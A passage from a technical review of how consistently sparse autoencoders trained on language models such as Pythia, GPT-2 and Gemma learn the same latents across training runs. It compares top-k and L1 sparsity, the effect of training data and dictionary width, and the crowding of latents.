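| 64 | 0.2% | 64.2% | about 64% |
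| 128 | 1.4% | 55.7% | about 56% |
| 256 | 69.3% | 3.4% | about 16% |

Dead latents therefore explain only part of the collapse at $k = 256$. Calibrating the similarity threshold separately for each $k$ did not remove the collapse either.

Sparse coding theory suggests another reason. If two different sets of $k$ active latents can produce the same reconstruction, the activations are ambiguous. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states that, to avoid this, the dictionary's spark (the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent) must exceed $2k$. In $d$ dimensions the spark is at most $d + 1$, so $k$ can be at most $d/2$. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, so $k = 256$ is exactly at the limit. This limit is theoretical, and a practical autoencoder could have trouble at a much smaller $k$.

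Song and colleagues use the same condition to argue that top-k can find a unique dictionary. Their theorem requires exactly k-sparse activations, zero reconstruction error and a special set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ inputs, where $n$ is the number of latents. Their small experiment had 16 latents and $k = 3$, for which the formula gives 940,800 inputs. They recovered the features almost perfectly with 50,000, so fewer inputs can be enough. For 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, the formula gives more than $10^{360}$ inputs. Real top-k autoencoders also leave some reconstruction error, so the theorem does not guarantee that separate training runs will agree.

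### More training data

Longer training makes the runs more alike. At $k = 64$, Lim and colleagues found that the share of stable latents rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after one billion, leaving out latents that had a counterpart in only one of the other two runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%. More training on the same objective is therefore unlikely to remove instability completely.

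*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) instead compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives the share of latents that matched the reference in both encoder and decoder.

| Language model | Rule | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU with L1 | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
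| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU with L1 | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU with L1 | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |

An autoencoder can reconstruct well long before its individual latents settle. After 5 million tokens on Gemma 2 2B, loss recovered for BatchTopK was on average only 0.007 below the reference, although hardly any latents matched.

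The higher figures for L1 are weaker evidence about the sparsity rule because Ghosh and colleagues do not show that the L1 and BatchTopK autoencoders had equal L0. Some of their L1 autoencoders for Gemma had more than 1,000 active latents.

The runs may also have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs from Ghosh and colleagues, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely with independent starts. If the runs did share starting weights, latents that barely moved during training would match automatically.

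### Why L1 might be more stable

Competition between latents for places may help explain why top-k is less stable, because a small random advantage early in training can decide which latent survives. L1, Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders have no such competition, and all were more stable than top-k on GPT-2. But HierarchicalTopK had slightly fewer unstable latents than JumpReLU even though its latents also compete, so competition alone does not determine stability. BatchTopK was no more stable than top-k, so fixing the number of active latents separately for each input doesn't seem to be the cause.

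L1 autoencoders may also agree more between runs because their objective is smooth, whereas the top-k loss jumps when one latent replaces another. No experiment here varied smoothness by itself, and JumpReLU and HierarchicalTopK are more stable than top-k even though they also have jumps. Paulo and Belrose attribute disagreement between runs to a non-convex loss with many local optima, but this does not explain L1's advantage, because its loss is also non-convex.

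A more promising explanation is that dictionaries with equal loss under a top-k constraint can have different losses under an L1 penalty. Suppose an input contains one feature at strength 1. An autoencoder can represent it with one latent in the feature's direction, or with two latents, one 30 degrees to each side, both active at 0.58.

| | One latent | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 1 | 1.15 |
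| L0 | 1 | 2 |
| Error, two latents allowed | 0 | 0 |
| Error, strongest latent only | 0 | 0.33 |

An L1 penalty and the L0 penalty in the original JumpReLU design both favour the single latent. HierarchicalTopK does too, because its loss includes the reconstruction from the strongest latent alone. Ordinary top-k with $k = 2$ favours neither solution unless another feature needs the second place. A larger k leaves more spare places, so it should allow more dictionaries that are equally good, which fits the fall in stability.

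Gerasimov and colleagues suggest in general terms that penalties and other constraints reduce the number of nearly equivalent solutions, but they did not test this separately. One could test it by adding an L1 penalty to a top-k autoencoder, varying its strength, and repeating the training with different seeds.

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squared weights of top-k autoencoders. The share of live latents that all three training runs had in common rose from below 2% to about 35%. But at $k = 40$, only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents were still alive. They suspect that most of the benefit came from the smaller effective dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary autoencoder of that size to check.

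The evidence on width is mixed. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between training runs when the autoencoders were wider. In later experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, widening the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the share of unstable latents from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

Crowding is the only explanation that researchers have tested in detail, and they tested it only in top-k autoencoders. Theory suggests that crowded directions should be unstable. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that sparse codes are guaranteed to be unique only under conditions such as low overlap between dictionary columns. Lim and colleagues also expected isolated latents to be more stable.

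More crowded latents tended to be more stable across training runs, where crowding is a latent's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. When one stable latent was compared with one unstable latent, the stable one was more crowded 82% of the time. Activation frequency identified the stable one only 61% of the time.

Lim and colleagues compared when matched latents were active to check whether crowded latents were easier to match just because many directions were nearby. The median correlation between a stable latent and its match in another run was 0.90, but at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so the matches were real counterparts.

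Crowding may indicate regions where the language model represents many important concepts. It does not explain the difference between L1 penalties and top-k constraints, because Lim and colleagues did not train any L1 autoencoders.

### When runs agree on the wrong feature

A latent that reappears in every run can still be wrong, because all the runs minimise the same loss. In the parent-and-child example, L1 favours a merged latent along the sum of the two directions. Runs that reach this solution all learn the same latent, so its similarity between runs is 1. Its similarity to the true child direction is 0.71, so a test with a threshold of 0.7 would count it and a correct child latent as the same feature.

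Stability can also mislead researchers who use it to choose k. Among the top-k autoencoders for GPT-2, $k = 32$ gave the most stable latents, but when k is below the number of features present, latents can mix features, and repeated training can find the same mixtures. Song and colleagues argue that agreement falls when k is too high or too low, in which case a peak in agreement would help identify a suitable k. The sweeps on GPT-2 and Pythia-70M started at $k = 32$ and $k = 64$, and agreement only declined from there, so they do not locate such a peak.

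Separate training runs can learn different dictionaries even when each closely matches the true features. Song and colleagues trained top-k autoencoders with 160 latents on data with 80 features. The latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to the latents from other runs, because several latents could match the same feature and different runs learned different features.

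Most of these experiments also used the same training data in the same order for every seed. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes runs easier to match, and that they did not test whether stability holds with a different order. A latent that reflects a peculiarity of the training text would reappear in every such run.
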